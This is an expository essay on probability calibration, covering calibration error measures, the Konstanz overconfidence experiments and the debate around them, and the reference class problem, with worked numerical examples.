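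A three-day example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose it rains on the first two days and stays dry on the third. A forecaster who says 2/3 every day is perfectly calibrated, though this forecast doesn't help tell the days apart. Three other forecasters say 1, 1 and 0; 1/2, 1 and 1/2; and 1, 1/2 and 1/2. They are perfectly calibrated too, but the four forecasts for the first day are 2/3, 1, 1/2 and 1, and at most one of these values could be the true probability of rain that day.

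Van Fraassen thinks that people may reasonably choose different reference classes, and that calibration does for credences what truth does for ordinary theories. The comparison fits a group of forecasts better than a single forecast, because two calibrated forecasters can disagree every day, whereas two true theories cannot contradict each other.

### Adding up credences

The groups need not consist of equal credences. Höltgen defines calibration for any finite set of events by a single condition, which is that the credences add up to the number of events that occur:

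*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*d*</sub> = *y*<sub>1</sub> + … + *y*<sub>*d*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the credence in event *i* and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is its outcome. Forecasts of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 2, so they are calibrated if exactly two of the four events occur. The 30 forecasts in the earlier example add up to 14 + 9 = 23, but only 20 events occurred. If all the credences in a set are equal, the condition is the ordinary one.

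Höltgen uses this definition to explain why probabilities are useful for decisions, even if none of them is true of anything. Suppose a person loses 3 units by being caught in the rain without an umbrella and 1 unit by carrying one on a dry day. If the forecast probability of rain is *p*, the expected loss is 3*p* without the umbrella and 1 − *p* with it, so the person should carry it whenever *p* is above 0.25.

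Now suppose the forecast is 0.1 on 20 days and 0.8 on another 10. The person leaves the umbrella at home on the 20 days and, by adding up the forecasts, expects 2 wet days and a loss of 6. On the other 10 days, the person carries the umbrella and expects 8 wet days, 2 dry days and a loss of 2. The expected total loss is 8. If the forecasts add up to the number of wet days in each group, the actual loss will be exactly 8, even though the person can't tell in advance which days will bring the losses. The same sums give a loss of 20 for always carrying the umbrella and 30 for never carrying it, so the person can also tell in advance which policy is best.

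The general result has the same explanation. Let *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(1) be what a person gains if event *i* occurs and *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(0) what the person gains if it does not. Then

Σ [*y*<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(1) + (1 − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(0)] = Σ [*p*<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(1) + (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(0)],

provided that the credences are calibrated on every set of events with the same stakes. The left side is the total gain and the right side is the total expected gain. Within a set of events with equal stakes, only the number that occur affects the total, and calibrated credences add up to that number. People who maximise expected gain will then actually do best among the policies for which the condition holds, without any assumption about chances.

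The condition is more demanding when the stakes vary. If umbrellas are less useful in high winds, the forecasts have to add up correctly on windy and calm days separately. Someone who wanted to compare every possible pattern of carrying an umbrella or leaving it at home would need forecasts of exactly 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. Höltgen acknowledges this, and offers the result partly as a reply to Perdomo and Recht, who think calibration is useful for little besides communication. The reply succeeds for decisions that recur many times with similar stakes, but it is much less useful to a person who faces a decision once, because the total then includes only one event.

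### Expected calibration error

Real forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. The most popular is the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = E | E[*y* | *p*] − *p* |.

Here E[*y* | *p*] is the frequency of truths among statements with credence *p*. The error is the absolute difference between this frequency and *p*, averaged over all the statements. For the record of 30 forecasts, this gives the same 0.10 as before. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes this measure as the de facto standard in machine learning.

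The formula is easy to apply to forecasters who use a few round numbers, but a computer model may produce a credence of 0.6931 only once. If every credence is different, each group has one member and each frequency is 0 or 1. A credence of 0.7 in a true statement then has an error of 0.3, just as it does under the harsh definition that grouping was meant to replace. Researchers therefore sort the credences into *bins*, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average credence in each bin with the frequency of truths there.

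The answer then depends on the choice of bins. Błasiok and colleagues cite two experimental studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. With wide bins, overconfidence at one end of a bin can cancel underconfidence at the other. With narrow bins, each frequency comes from only a few cases, so luck creates gaps between belief and frequency. Suppose that every statement at 0.7 or 0.9 in the record of 30 had exactly that chance of being true, independently of the rest. The forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, but the calculated error on 30 statements would still average about 0.08, so the figure of 0.10 is only slightly more than luck alone would produce.

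In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) confirm that binned estimates tend to be too high, and prove that no unbiased estimate exists even in the simplest setting. They propose fitting a correction to one part of the record, for example by lowering credences near 0.7, and then measuring on the rest how much of the error the correction captures. An imperfect correction captures only part of it, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true error. A researcher can use this method to show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but a low estimate may only mean that the method failed to find the right correction.

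Expected calibration error can also change sharply when forecasts barely change, a defect in its definition that better estimates do not fix. Suppose it rains on 50 out of 100 days and the forecast is 0.5 every day. The expected calibration error is 0. If each forecast moves slightly towards the outcome, to 0.51 on the wet days and 0.49 on the dry ones, every forecast improves. But it now always rains after a forecast of 0.51 and never after 0.49, so the gap is 0.49 in both groups, and so is the expected calibration error. Grouping the new forecasts into five equal bins puts them all between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives an error of 0, while ten equal bins separate them at 0.5 and give an error of 0.49.

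The jump is defensible because the nudged forecasts contain enough information to predict the rain perfectly, and people who take them at face value waste that information. With the umbrella costs above, such people would carry an umbrella every day, including the 50 dry ones. Gopalan and Hu discuss a measure of this waste, the *calibration decision loss*. It is the most anyone could lose on average by taking the forecasts at face value instead of making the best use of them, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. It is never more than twice the expected calibration error, so a low expected calibration error protects people who trust the forecasts.

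This defence has some merit, but it relies on treating calibration error as a measure of missed opportunities. Someone who wants to know how wrong the forecasts are would find it hard to accept that 0.51 and 0.49 are much worse than 0.5.

### Measures that change gradually

*Smooth calibration error* removes the jump by ignoring abrupt patterns. An auditor could multiply *y* − *p* for each statement by a weight between −1 and 1, then take the average. The weight may depend only on the credence *p*, and the auditor chooses the weights that make the average as large as possible. If any such weights are allowed, the largest average is the expected calibration error. On the nudged forecasts, the auditor would use −1 for 0.49 and 1 for 0.51, and get 0.49.

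The smooth version requires the weights of two credences to differ by no more than the credences do. The weights for 0.49 and 0.51 can then differ by at most 0.02, so the largest possible average is about 0.005. In the record of 30 forecasts, no group has more truths than its credence implies, so the auditor can use the same weight for every group, and the result is still 0.10.

Błasiok and colleagues propose a more direct definition. The *distance to calibration* is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Moving each of the nudged forecasts by 0.01, back to 0.5, does this, so their distance is at most 0.01. The forecasts in the record of 30 add up to 23 but would have to add up to 20 to be perfectly calibrated, so the average change must be at least 3/30. Lowering the 20 forecasts of 0.7 to 0.55 calibrates the record with exactly that average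 change, so the distance is 0.10.

The distance is close to what people mean by how nearly calibrated a forecaster is, but forecasts and outcomes alone do not always determine it. Gopalan and Hu show this with an example, given here in round numbers. A forecaster says 0.6 on 100 days and 0.4 on another 100, and it rains on half the days in each group. If the forecaster cannot tell the days within a group apart, the only repair is to say 0.5 every day, and the distance is 0.1. If the wet and dry days in each group differ in some feature, such as wind direction, the forecaster can instead lower the forecast from 0.6 to 0.4 on 10 of the dry days and raise it from 0.4 to 0.6 on 10 of the wet ones. It then rains on 60 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.6 and on 40 of the 100 with a forecast of 0.4. This changes 20 of the 200 forecasts by 0.2 each, so the distance is only 0.02.

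The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases, so a measure that uses only these cannot distinguish a distance of 0.1 from one of 0.02. The distances differ because different features of the days count in each case. A forecaster's distance from calibration therefore depends on a list of features, as *p*\* did, even though calibration seemed to make such lists unnecessary.

The distance is hard to compute even when the features are known. Qiao proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has one. Estimating the distance also requires more cases as the number of different cases that could occur grows. Smooth calibration error is probably the best available substitute in practice. It takes much less computation and needs far fewer cases, and it is within a factor of two of the smallest distance that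 the forecasts and outcomes allow.

A small smooth calibration error offers little protection to people who act on the forecasts. If the earlier nudge is reversed, so that the forecast is 0.49 on the 50 wet days and 0.51 on the 50 dry ones, the smooth calibration error is still only about 0.005. But someone who bets on rain whenever the forecast is above 0.5, and against it otherwise, will lose every bet, and would win every bet by doing the opposite. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that such extreme cases exist however small the smooth error is.

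They also discuss a remedy, which is to add a little random noise to each forecast before acting on it. With noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, the person in the example wins 45% of the bets, almost as many as by tossing a coin. The remedy works because it stops people from acting on differences too small for the smooth measure to register. But it is an odd thing to ask of people, and the guarantee is fairly weak because the bound on the loss shrinks only with the square root of the smooth error.

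According to Gopalan and Hu, no single measure yet protects decision makers, is easy to estimate, changes gradually and also extends to questions with more than two answers. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) reviews five existing measures and adds another.

### What the error belongs to

People who compare credences with frequencies also have to choose which quantities should match. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, illustrate this with a system that Wisconsin's public schools use to predict which pupils will graduate on time. The system gives each pupil a probability of doing so, and the education authorities sort pupils into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The system is not calibrated in the ordinary sense, because pupils with a given probability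 do not graduate at that rate. The average probability in each risk category does not match the category's graduation rate either. But pupils in the high-risk category graduate least often, so the category is accurate in a looser sense. Derr and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no "right" definition of calibration, and that the choice depends on the purpose of the predictions.

All these definitions assign error to a set of beliefs under some way of grouping them, not to any single belief. In the record of 30 forecasts, the 20 at 0.7 are too high by 0.15 as a group. This does not imply that any particular one of them is too high by 0.15.

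People can use a group's error to correct the next forecast, but this doesn't show that each forecast in the group had that error. Dawid mentions a common suggestion that if it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, a listener might do best to treat the next 30% as 20%. Someone with the record of 30 forecasts would likewise treat the next 0.7 as 0.55. This is sensible for a listener who knows nothing else. It would have made the 20 forecasts of 0.7 calibrated as a group, but it would also have moved the 11 that came true further from their outcomes. The correction also depends on the grouping. If 8 of the 20 forecasts were about snow and 7 of those came true, a listener who grouped forecasts by subject would raise the next 0.7 for snow instead of lowering it.

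## Asking people for frequencies instead of degrees of belief

After a quiz, a researcher could ask people, "How many of these 50 answers did you get right?" instead of asking for their credence in each answer. This question has a definite correct answer. If a person says 30 and the count is 26, the estimate is too high by 4, and the researcher can calculate that error without knowing a true probability.

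### The Konstanz experiments

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, put both kinds of question to the same people. In the first of two experiments, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zipper dates from before or after 1920. For each question they chose one of two answers and marked their confidence in it, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. After all 50, they estimated how many they had got right. Another 97 students took part in the second experiment, which used a similar procedure. These were the averages:

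| | First experiment (80 people) | Second experiment (97 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Estimated share of correct answers | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Actual share of correct answers | 0.53 | 0.56 |

(A summary by Gigerenzer also gives the actual share in the first experiment as 0.52. The unrounded figure is 52.9%.)

The students overestimated their knowledge by about 15 percentage points when judged by their confidence, but slightly underestimated it when judged by their frequency estimates. Other attempts to reduce overconfidence had much less effect. In the first experiment, the researchers warned half of the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, and offered half of them a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. Neither measure lowered the students' confidence.

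At the end, the students also estimated how often they had been right at each level of confidence. They thought that 93% of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were correct, and 89% were. For answers marked between 81% and 90%, they estimated 73%, and the true figure was 75%. So they did not take "85% confident" to mean "right 85% of the time".

In the second experiment, the researchers told the students, aloud and in writing, that X% of the answers they marked X% should be correct. The gap between confidence and estimated frequency remained. Of the 97 students, 67 later estimated that some of their "100%" answers were wrong. In interviews, most of them said they had been fully confident of each answer and knew that a few would be wrong, but didn't know which ones to change.

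### Whether the gap breaks a rule of probability

Gigerenzer argues that overconfidence of this kind does not violate probability theory, because no rule of probability requires a credence in one answer to equal the share of correct answers in a long series. Von Mises would not give the single answer a probability, and de Finetti required only that credences be coherent. On this view, subtracting a frequency from a confidence compares "apples with oranges". The students' estimated and actual numbers of correct answers are both frequencies, so they can be compared, and the students did well in that comparison.

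Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, replies that this misdescribes the experiments, because researchers compare the frequency with a credence that a person gave to many answers, not one. Vranas also takes up an example that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used against Gigerenzer in 1996, in which a surgeon tells a patient that she is 99% confident of his complete recovery. The patient may reasonably be upset to learn that she is right only 75% of the time when she says this.

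Gigerenzer replied privately to Vranas that a few reasonable examples cannot justify a general norm. Vranas thinks the examples at least shift the burden of proof to people who doubt the norm, but concedes that a surgeon's forecast differs from a quiz answer. So the examples do not straightforwardly show that overconfidence in the laboratory is an error.

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, make a more modest argument that does apply to the laboratory. Researchers explicitly tell people to use the scale so that 70% of the answers they mark "70%" are correct, and some have paid people according to how well they do this. People who get far fewer than 70% of those answers right have at least failed to follow the instructions.

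Gigerenzer is right that no rule of probability connects credences with the actual frequency of correct answers. But a coherent person's credences must add up to the number of correct answers they expect, whether or not the answers are independent. In the first experiment, the students' average confidence of 0.67 in 50 answers should have led them to expect 33 or 34 correct answers, but they estimated about 26. De Finetti, whom Gigerenzer cites in the students' defence, would have considered such a conflict a fault.

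The students might be excused if their estimate was the number they thought most likely, which can differ from the expected number, or if they became less confident after looking back over the whole quiz. The interviews count against the second excuse, at least for the "100%" answers, because the students defended both their certainty about each answer and their belief that some were wrong. Not knowing which answers were wrong was no reason to leave them all at 100%, because someone who expects 93 out of 100 such answers to be correct can give each a credence of 0.93, or mark 95%, which was on the scale.

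The students therefore seem to have known something about their own reliability that they did not use when they judged single answers. This fits another result from the second experiment, in which some of the students estimated their number of correct answers after every 2 questions instead of every 50. On the general-knowledge questions, the gap between confidence and estimated frequency was 19 percentage points for blocks of 50 and 7 for blocks of 2. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people can easily remember two confidence ratings and base their estimate on them.

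### Gigerenzer's answers

Kahneman and Tversky objected in 1996 that people also make large errors when they judge frequencies. Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that he had never claimed otherwise, and that the theory behind the Konstanz experiments predicts when frequency judgments will fail. He was more concerned with how psychologists choose their standards. He wrote that a practising statistician first studies the content of a problem, then works out assumptions and builds a model, whereas Kahneman and Tversky started with a rule of probability and added the content afterwards.

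In *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?*, his reply to Vranas, Gigerenzer (2001) rejected the suggestion that he recognised no standards for single cases. He wanted standards designed for particular situations, partly because a single-event probability can be ambiguous. A psychiatrist he knew used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% probability of developing a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. Many thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. After the psychiatrist began saying instead that three to five out of every ten patients have such a problem, patients became less anxious about the drug.

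Gigerenzer also described a study by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor in which forensic experts read summaries of real cases of violent patients. Some judged the probability that a patient, say Mr Jones, would commit a violent act, and others judged how many out of 100 people like Mr Jones would. The first group answered about 0.30 and the second about 20 out of 100. Gigerenzer pointed out that "30%" could refer to 100 men like Mr Jones or to 100 weekends on which Mr Jones is free, and the two figures need not be equal.

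This is a good reason to tell patients which frequency a percentage refers to. It is a weaker defence of overconfidence in quizzes, because the students in the second Konstanz experiment knew which frequency their percentages should match and were still overconfident.

### Whether the questions cause the overconfidence

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the difference between confidence and estimated frequency to the different experiences people draw on for each. A student who is asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first tries to remember the populations. If that fails, the student thinks of German cities in general and looks for a cue, such as whether only one of the two has a team in the top football league. In West Germany in 1988–89, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A student who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the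 team and be about 91% confident. A student who finds no cue will guess and say 50%. But when estimating how many answers were correct, a student recalls how well earlier quizzes went.

On this theory, people's confidence can match how often a cue is right across all pairs of cities but exceed how often it is right on a quiz. Suppose 100 pairs of cities differ in the football cue, which gives the right answer for 91 of them. A quiz writer who likes surprising questions picks 20 pairs, including all 9 exceptions. Students who follow the cue will be 91% confident of each answer but right about only 11 of the 20, or 55%. Gigerenzer's example of such a question is whether New York or Rome is further south. Most people choose Rome because it is warmer, but the answer is New York.

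The theory predicts that overconfidence will disappear if researchers pick the questions at random. To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked the 80 students in the first experiment which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students' mean confidence was 70.8%, and 71.7% of their answers were correct.

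The students' frequency estimates, however, were now too low by about 9 correct answers in each block of 50. This error, about 18 percentage points, was larger than the overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions. One student estimated 28, 30, 23, 25, 23 and 23 correct answers for the six blocks, and the actual counts were 40, 38, 40, 36, 35 and 32.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this too. They compare the students to a wine taster whose friend likes to test him with untypical bottles. If the friend secretly switches to ordinary bottles, the taster will still expect a poor score. Similarly, the students estimated they had got only a little over half of the city questions right, about the same share as for the general-knowledge questions, although they actually got 72% of the city questions right and 53% of the general-knowledge questions. Their estimates for the general-knowledge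 questions may have been accurate mainly because that quiz was about as hard as they expected quizzes to be.

Critics instead attributed the confidence results to the random questions being easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Brenner and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which Griffin and Tversky picked pairs of American states at random and asked people which state had the larger population. Mean confidence was 75% but only 68% of the answers were correct, so random selection had not removed the overconfidence.

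The Konstanz researchers compared the general-knowledge questions with 50 city questions picked to be equally hard, and the students were about as overconfident on both. This shows that the subject matter did not cause the overconfidence, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations, because picking city questions that many students got wrong produces questions that are both hard and misleading.

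Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 sets of results from quizzes in which each question had two possible answers. In 35 of these, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. In the other 95, they had chosen the questions some other way or had not explained how. Mean confidence was 0.73 in both groups, but the share of correct answers was 0.72 for the random questions and 0.64 for the others, so average overconfidence was 0.01 for the random questions and 0.09 for the others.

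To separate selection from difficulty, Juslin and colleagues then looked only at quizzes in which people got less than 70% right, and matched the selected and random quizzes so that both groups averaged 65%. Average overconfidence was 0.10 for the selected questions and 0.05 for the random ones. Gigerenzer cited this review in 2001 as showing that overconfidence disappears with random sampling. It did disappear on average across all 35 random sets, but the hard random sets still showed half as much overconfidence as the hard selected ones.

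Some of what remained may come from how researchers measure overconfidence. The confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, so people's average confidence can't be too low when they know nothing and get half of the answers right, and it can't be too high when they get everything right. Juslin and colleagues estimate that random variation in how people use the scale would by itself produce overconfidence of 0.06 at the bottom and underconfidence of 0.06 at the top. Luck in the choice of questions has a similar effect. If a quiz happens to contain several unusually tricky questions, people get fewer answers right, so the quiz looks hard and they look overconfident. When the researchers corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems, the relation between difficulty and overconfidence shrank by about two thirds and was no longer clearly different from zero.

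The review makes a strong case that much of the overconfidence in quizzes came from the choice of questions, but it doesn't show that the same is true of other beliefs. Brenner and colleagues mention overconfidence in doctors' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recessions, where nobody selects the cases to be misleading. They also doubt that random sampling has a clear meaning for most knowledge. You can list every large West German city and draw some at random, but there is no such list of everything a person might know.

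### An experiment in which frequency estimates were overconfident

In the Konstanz experiments, people thought about their own record when they estimated frequencies and about cities when they gave confidences. Brenner and colleagues designed an experiment in which both judgments relied on the same evidence, to test whether the difference in results came from the type of number or from the evidence.

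First, 206 Stanford students rated themselves on three personality scales, such as introvert or extrovert. They also answered 50 questions about their habits and preferences, including whether they enjoyed gambling, and chose one occupation from each of 28 pairs. Another 39 students then saw personality profiles, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and predicted the answers. Some predicted how one randomly chosen person with the profile had answered and said how confident they were. The others predicted which answer most people with the profile had given, and estimated the percentage who had given it.

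The two groups gave practically the same numbers, and both were overconfident. Across all the questions, the average judgment was 72.1% and the average accuracy was 59.6%. When the study was repeated in Israel, the figures were 76.9% and 56.7%.

Both groups seem to have relied on how well an answer fitted the profile. When other students judged which answer was more typical of each profile, their judgments closely matched the predictions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.89 for the two profiles. The predictions' correlations with the true answers were only 0.48 and 0.55. A third group of students, who estimated how students in general would answer without seeing any profile, had correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 with the true answers, so the predictors would have done better to ignore the profiles.

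This refutes the idea that people stop being overconfident whenever they express a judgment as a frequency. It is weaker evidence against the theory of Gigerenzer and colleagues, which concerns people's estimates of how many of their own answers are correct and also attributes the difference to the experience people draw on. Brenner and colleagues quote an example from Griffin and Tversky that would fit either account. A sportscaster compares the two teams when he predicts one game, but thinks about how hard such predictions usually are when he estimates how many games he will predict correctly.

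### How many answers, but not which

The main advantage of a frequency question is that a single answer can be wrong. In the Stanford experiment, the researchers could check each estimated percentage against the actual percentage of students with that profile. For one profile, the average estimate was too high on 87% of the questions. Nobody could find a similar error in one person's credence of 0.72 that a particular student enjoys gambling.

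An estimate can be wrong without bad judgment, because the count also depends on luck. A student who gives each of 50 answers a credence of 0.52, and treats them as independent, should expect an estimate of 26 correct to miss by about 3. If 29 are correct, the student has little reason to think that 0.52 was the wrong credence.

Asking for frequencies loses any information about particular answers. Two students might both estimate, correctly, that they got 40 out of 50 answers right. Suppose the first is certain of 30 answers, all correct, and guessed the other 20, getting half right, while the second has a credence of 0.8 in every answer. If both have time to look up 20 answers, the first will check the guesses and finish with 50 correct answers. The second has no reason to check one answer rather than another, and can expect to find only 4 of the 10 mistakes. Both students give the same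 answer to the frequency question, although the first knows much more about where the mistakes are.

Researchers can recover some of this information by asking for a separate frequency at each level of confidence, as Gigerenzer and colleagues did, but then people have to give credences first. The same difficulty arises when a surgeon says that 75 out of 100 patients recover completely from an operation. Researchers can check her claim against hospital records, but her patient will still want to know how confident to be of his own recovery.

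## How the choice of group changes the verdict

A surgeon who says that 75 out of 100 patients recover completely has to explain which patients she means. The share may differ among all her patients, her patients under 50, and everyone who has had the operation at her hospital. People can compare a credence with a frequency without knowing any true probability, but they have to choose a group first, and the same credence can look right in one group and wrong in another.

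### The reference class problem

Angelina Jolie had a preventive double mastectomy after her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to the website of Myriad Genetics, a genetic testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by the age of 70 for people with a mutation in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene. The 87% is therefore a figure for a *reference class*, a group whose frequency is applied to a single case within it.

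Jolie had a BRCA1 mutation, so she was in this class. She also belonged to other classes, each with its own frequency of breast cancer. One was American women, about one in eight of whom develop the disease during their lives. Another was BRCA1 carriers who had reached the age of 37 without it. Their risk by 70 is lower than the risk for all BRCA1 carriers from birth, because some carriers fall ill before 37.

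The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rules out the class of all American women, but it doesn't always give a single answer. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students fail statistics. Neither class is narrower than the other, and the only class inside both, Karl's own attempts at the statistics exam, has no members yet. Someone with everyone's results in every exam could try to combine Karl's ability with the exam's difficulty. Dawid notes that a method exists in principle, but it needs advanced mathematics and is very hard to carry out.

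Narrowing the class also leaves less data. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months, an insurer could look at people who match him in age, sex, smoking, diet, drinking and exercise. Each added detail makes the match closer and the group smaller, until only Sam is left. Dawid sees little evidence that the frequency settles on a stable value as the group shrinks.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this *reference class problem* affects not only theories such as von Mises's, which define probability as a frequency, but also versions of their main rivals. People who define probability by counting equally likely cases have to decide how to divide up the cases, and different divisions give different answers. People who define it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result have to decide how much of the set-up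 to describe. A coin tossed by hand may have a tendency of 1/2 to land heads, but a coin tossed at a particular speed from a particular height may be certain to land heads. People who define it as support from evidence have to decide what the evidence includes. Hájek accepts that some theories seem to avoid the problem, but thinks they do so by leaving it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

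*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that doctors can't avoid the problem by calling the 87% their own credence, because they would still have to work out which objective facts should constrain that credence. De Finetti could reply that coherence is the only constraint. That position is consistent, but people who hold it can't say that 20% would have been a mistake for Jolie's doctors, and we compare credences with frequencies in order to make judgments of that kind.

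### A perfect record of incoherent forecasts

Calibration seems to avoid the choice of a reference class, because it groups statements by the credences people give them. But this is also a way of choosing a class, and it can hide obvious faults. Van Fraassen gives an example in which a forecaster answers the same three questions on each of 100 days:

| Statement | Credence each day | Days on which it was true |
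|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 0.3 | 0 |
| It will rain or snow | 0.5 | 50 |
| It will rain, snow or hail | 0.3 | 60 |

The forecaster gave a credence of 0.3 to 200 statements, of which 60 were true, and a credence of 0.5 to 100 statements, of which 50 were true. The frequencies match the credences exactly, so the record is perfectly calibrated. Yet the forecaster is incoherent, because they gave "rain or snow" more credence than "rain, snow or hail", even though the first implies the second. Someone could use this to win money from the forecaster whatever the weather, just as they could from the person in Toronto who gave snow more credence than precipitation.

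Van Fraassen's solution is to split the statements by subject as well as by credence. The gaps between credence and frequency are then 0.3 for rain, 0 for rain or snow, and 0.3 for all three, so the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.2 even though the forecasts and the weather are the same.

Splitting can go too far, however. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a person gives a credence of 1/6 to rain and also 1/6 to no rain, which is absurd, and then gives 1/6 to a one on each of 1,000 tosses of a fair die. One of the two weather statements is true, and about 167 of the tosses will be ones, so about 168 of the 1,002 statements will be true, which is very close to one in six. Splitting the statements by subject keeps the die tosses from masking the error in the weather credences, but it leaves the statement about rain in a group by itself.

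In *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, Mahtani (2014) doubts that people should have to be calibrated when the group contains only one statement. Someone who gives every card in a pack a credence of 1/4 of being a diamond is perfectly calibrated, but someone who has only ever thought about one of the cards and gives it the same credence is not, because the frequency in a group of one is either 0 or 1. Caie suggests asking what would happen if we added more relevant statements.

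Someone then has to decide which statements are relevant. Van Fraassen adds only imaginary cases about which the person would have exactly the same credences, and asks whether any pattern of outcomes could bring the enlarged record close to calibration. No pattern could do this for the person who gives 1/6 to both rain and no rain, because the two frequencies must add up to 1, so at least one of them will be 1/3 or more away from 1/6. But credences of 0.7 and 0.3 pass, as do 0.01 and 0.99, because we can assign the imaginary days any weather. The test detects incoherence without any real frequencies, but it can't show that a coherent forecaster is too confident of rain.

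### Question lists that decide the result in advance

The choice of questions affects calibration even for a coherent person, whose credences all come from one probability distribution. *What is calibration?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how to write two lists of questions, which can be about the same facts, so that such a person is certain to be perfectly calibrated on one and very badly calibrated on the other.

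Suppose a wheel stops at a random point *X* between 0 and 1, and a person thinks every point is equally likely. We can guarantee that the person is well calibrated by choosing statements about the first 100 decimal digits of *X*. For each digit, we include ten statements, one for each possible value from 0 to 9. The person gives each statement a credence of 0.1. Exactly one statement in each set of ten is true, so exactly 100 of the 1,000 statements are true wherever the wheel stops.

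The same method works for other credences. For 0.3, the list contains every statement that a digit is one of three given numbers. There are 120 ways to choose three numbers out of ten, and the correct number is in 36 of them, so exactly 30% of the statements are true. Combining such lists can produce one on which the person is perfectly calibrated at every credence that is a fraction.

The person is certain to be badly calibrated if the questions are instead whether *X* is below 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 0.99. The person's credences match these numbers, as they should. Suppose the wheel stops at 0.637. Every statement with a credence of 0.64 or more is then true, and every other statement is false. All the statements with credences from 0.70 to 0.79 are true, instead of about three quarters of them, and all those with credences from 0.20 to 0.29 are false. If each credence is its own group,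 the average gap between the credence and the fraction of true statements is about 0.27, and it would be at least 0.25 wherever the wheel stopped.

The digits of *X* determine which of these 99 statements are true, so the person did not know more about one list than about the other. The perfect result on the digits does not reflect any skill. The record would still have been perfect if someone had rigged the wheel to stop at 0.666…, even though the person's credence of 0.1 that a digit is a 6 would have been much too low 100 times in a row.

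One could object that nobody would use the bad list, because statements with similar credences on it are almost the same statement. "*X* is below 0.70" and "*X* is below 0.71" have the same truth value unless the wheel stops between 0.70 and 0.71. *What is calibration?* accepts this, but describes the list as an extreme version of what happens when one important event settles many real questions.

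The list also shows how a calibration curve can lead someone to correct credences that need no correction. Someone who took the results for *X* seriously would conclude that credences of 0.64 or more should have been 1 and the rest 0. If they applied this correction to a second, independent spin, they would be certain that the wheel would stop below 0.70, and they would be wrong 30% of the time.

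### Many questions with one cause

Real questions are often connected by a common cause. A comment on *What is calibration?* gives the example of companies that are likely to fail together in an economic downturn. A forecaster thinks that there is a 4% chance of a downturn, that each company has a 70% chance of failing if one happens and that each has a 2.3% chance of failing otherwise. The credence that any particular company will fail is

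0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.023 ≈ 0.05.

Suppose the forecaster gives this 5% to each of 100 companies, and is right about everything, including the chance of a downturn. In most years there is no downturn and about 2 companies fail, so the forecaster looks slightly underconfident that companies will survive. In a downturn about 70 fail, and the forecaster looks far too confident.

If the companies failed independently, the number of failures would have a standard deviation of about 2, and 70 failures would be practically impossible. With the common cause, the standard deviation is about 13, so a record of 100 connected companies gives an estimate of the failure rate no more precise than a record of three independent ones.

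One remedy in the comment is to ask about the common cause, a downturn, separately. The forecaster gives a 4% credence that a downturn will happen and two credences that each company will fail, one for a year with a downturn and one, 2.3%, for a year without. If no downturn happens, a tester compares the 2.3% with the share of companies that failed. Failures are much closer to independent in such a year, so 10 failures out of 100 would be good evidence against the 2.3%.

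This works well for the part of the forecast it can test. But the 70% remains untested until there is a downturn, and the 4% is a credence in a single event. The tester has moved the uncertainty about the economy from 100 forecasts into one, and a single year's outcome can do little to show whether 4% was too high.

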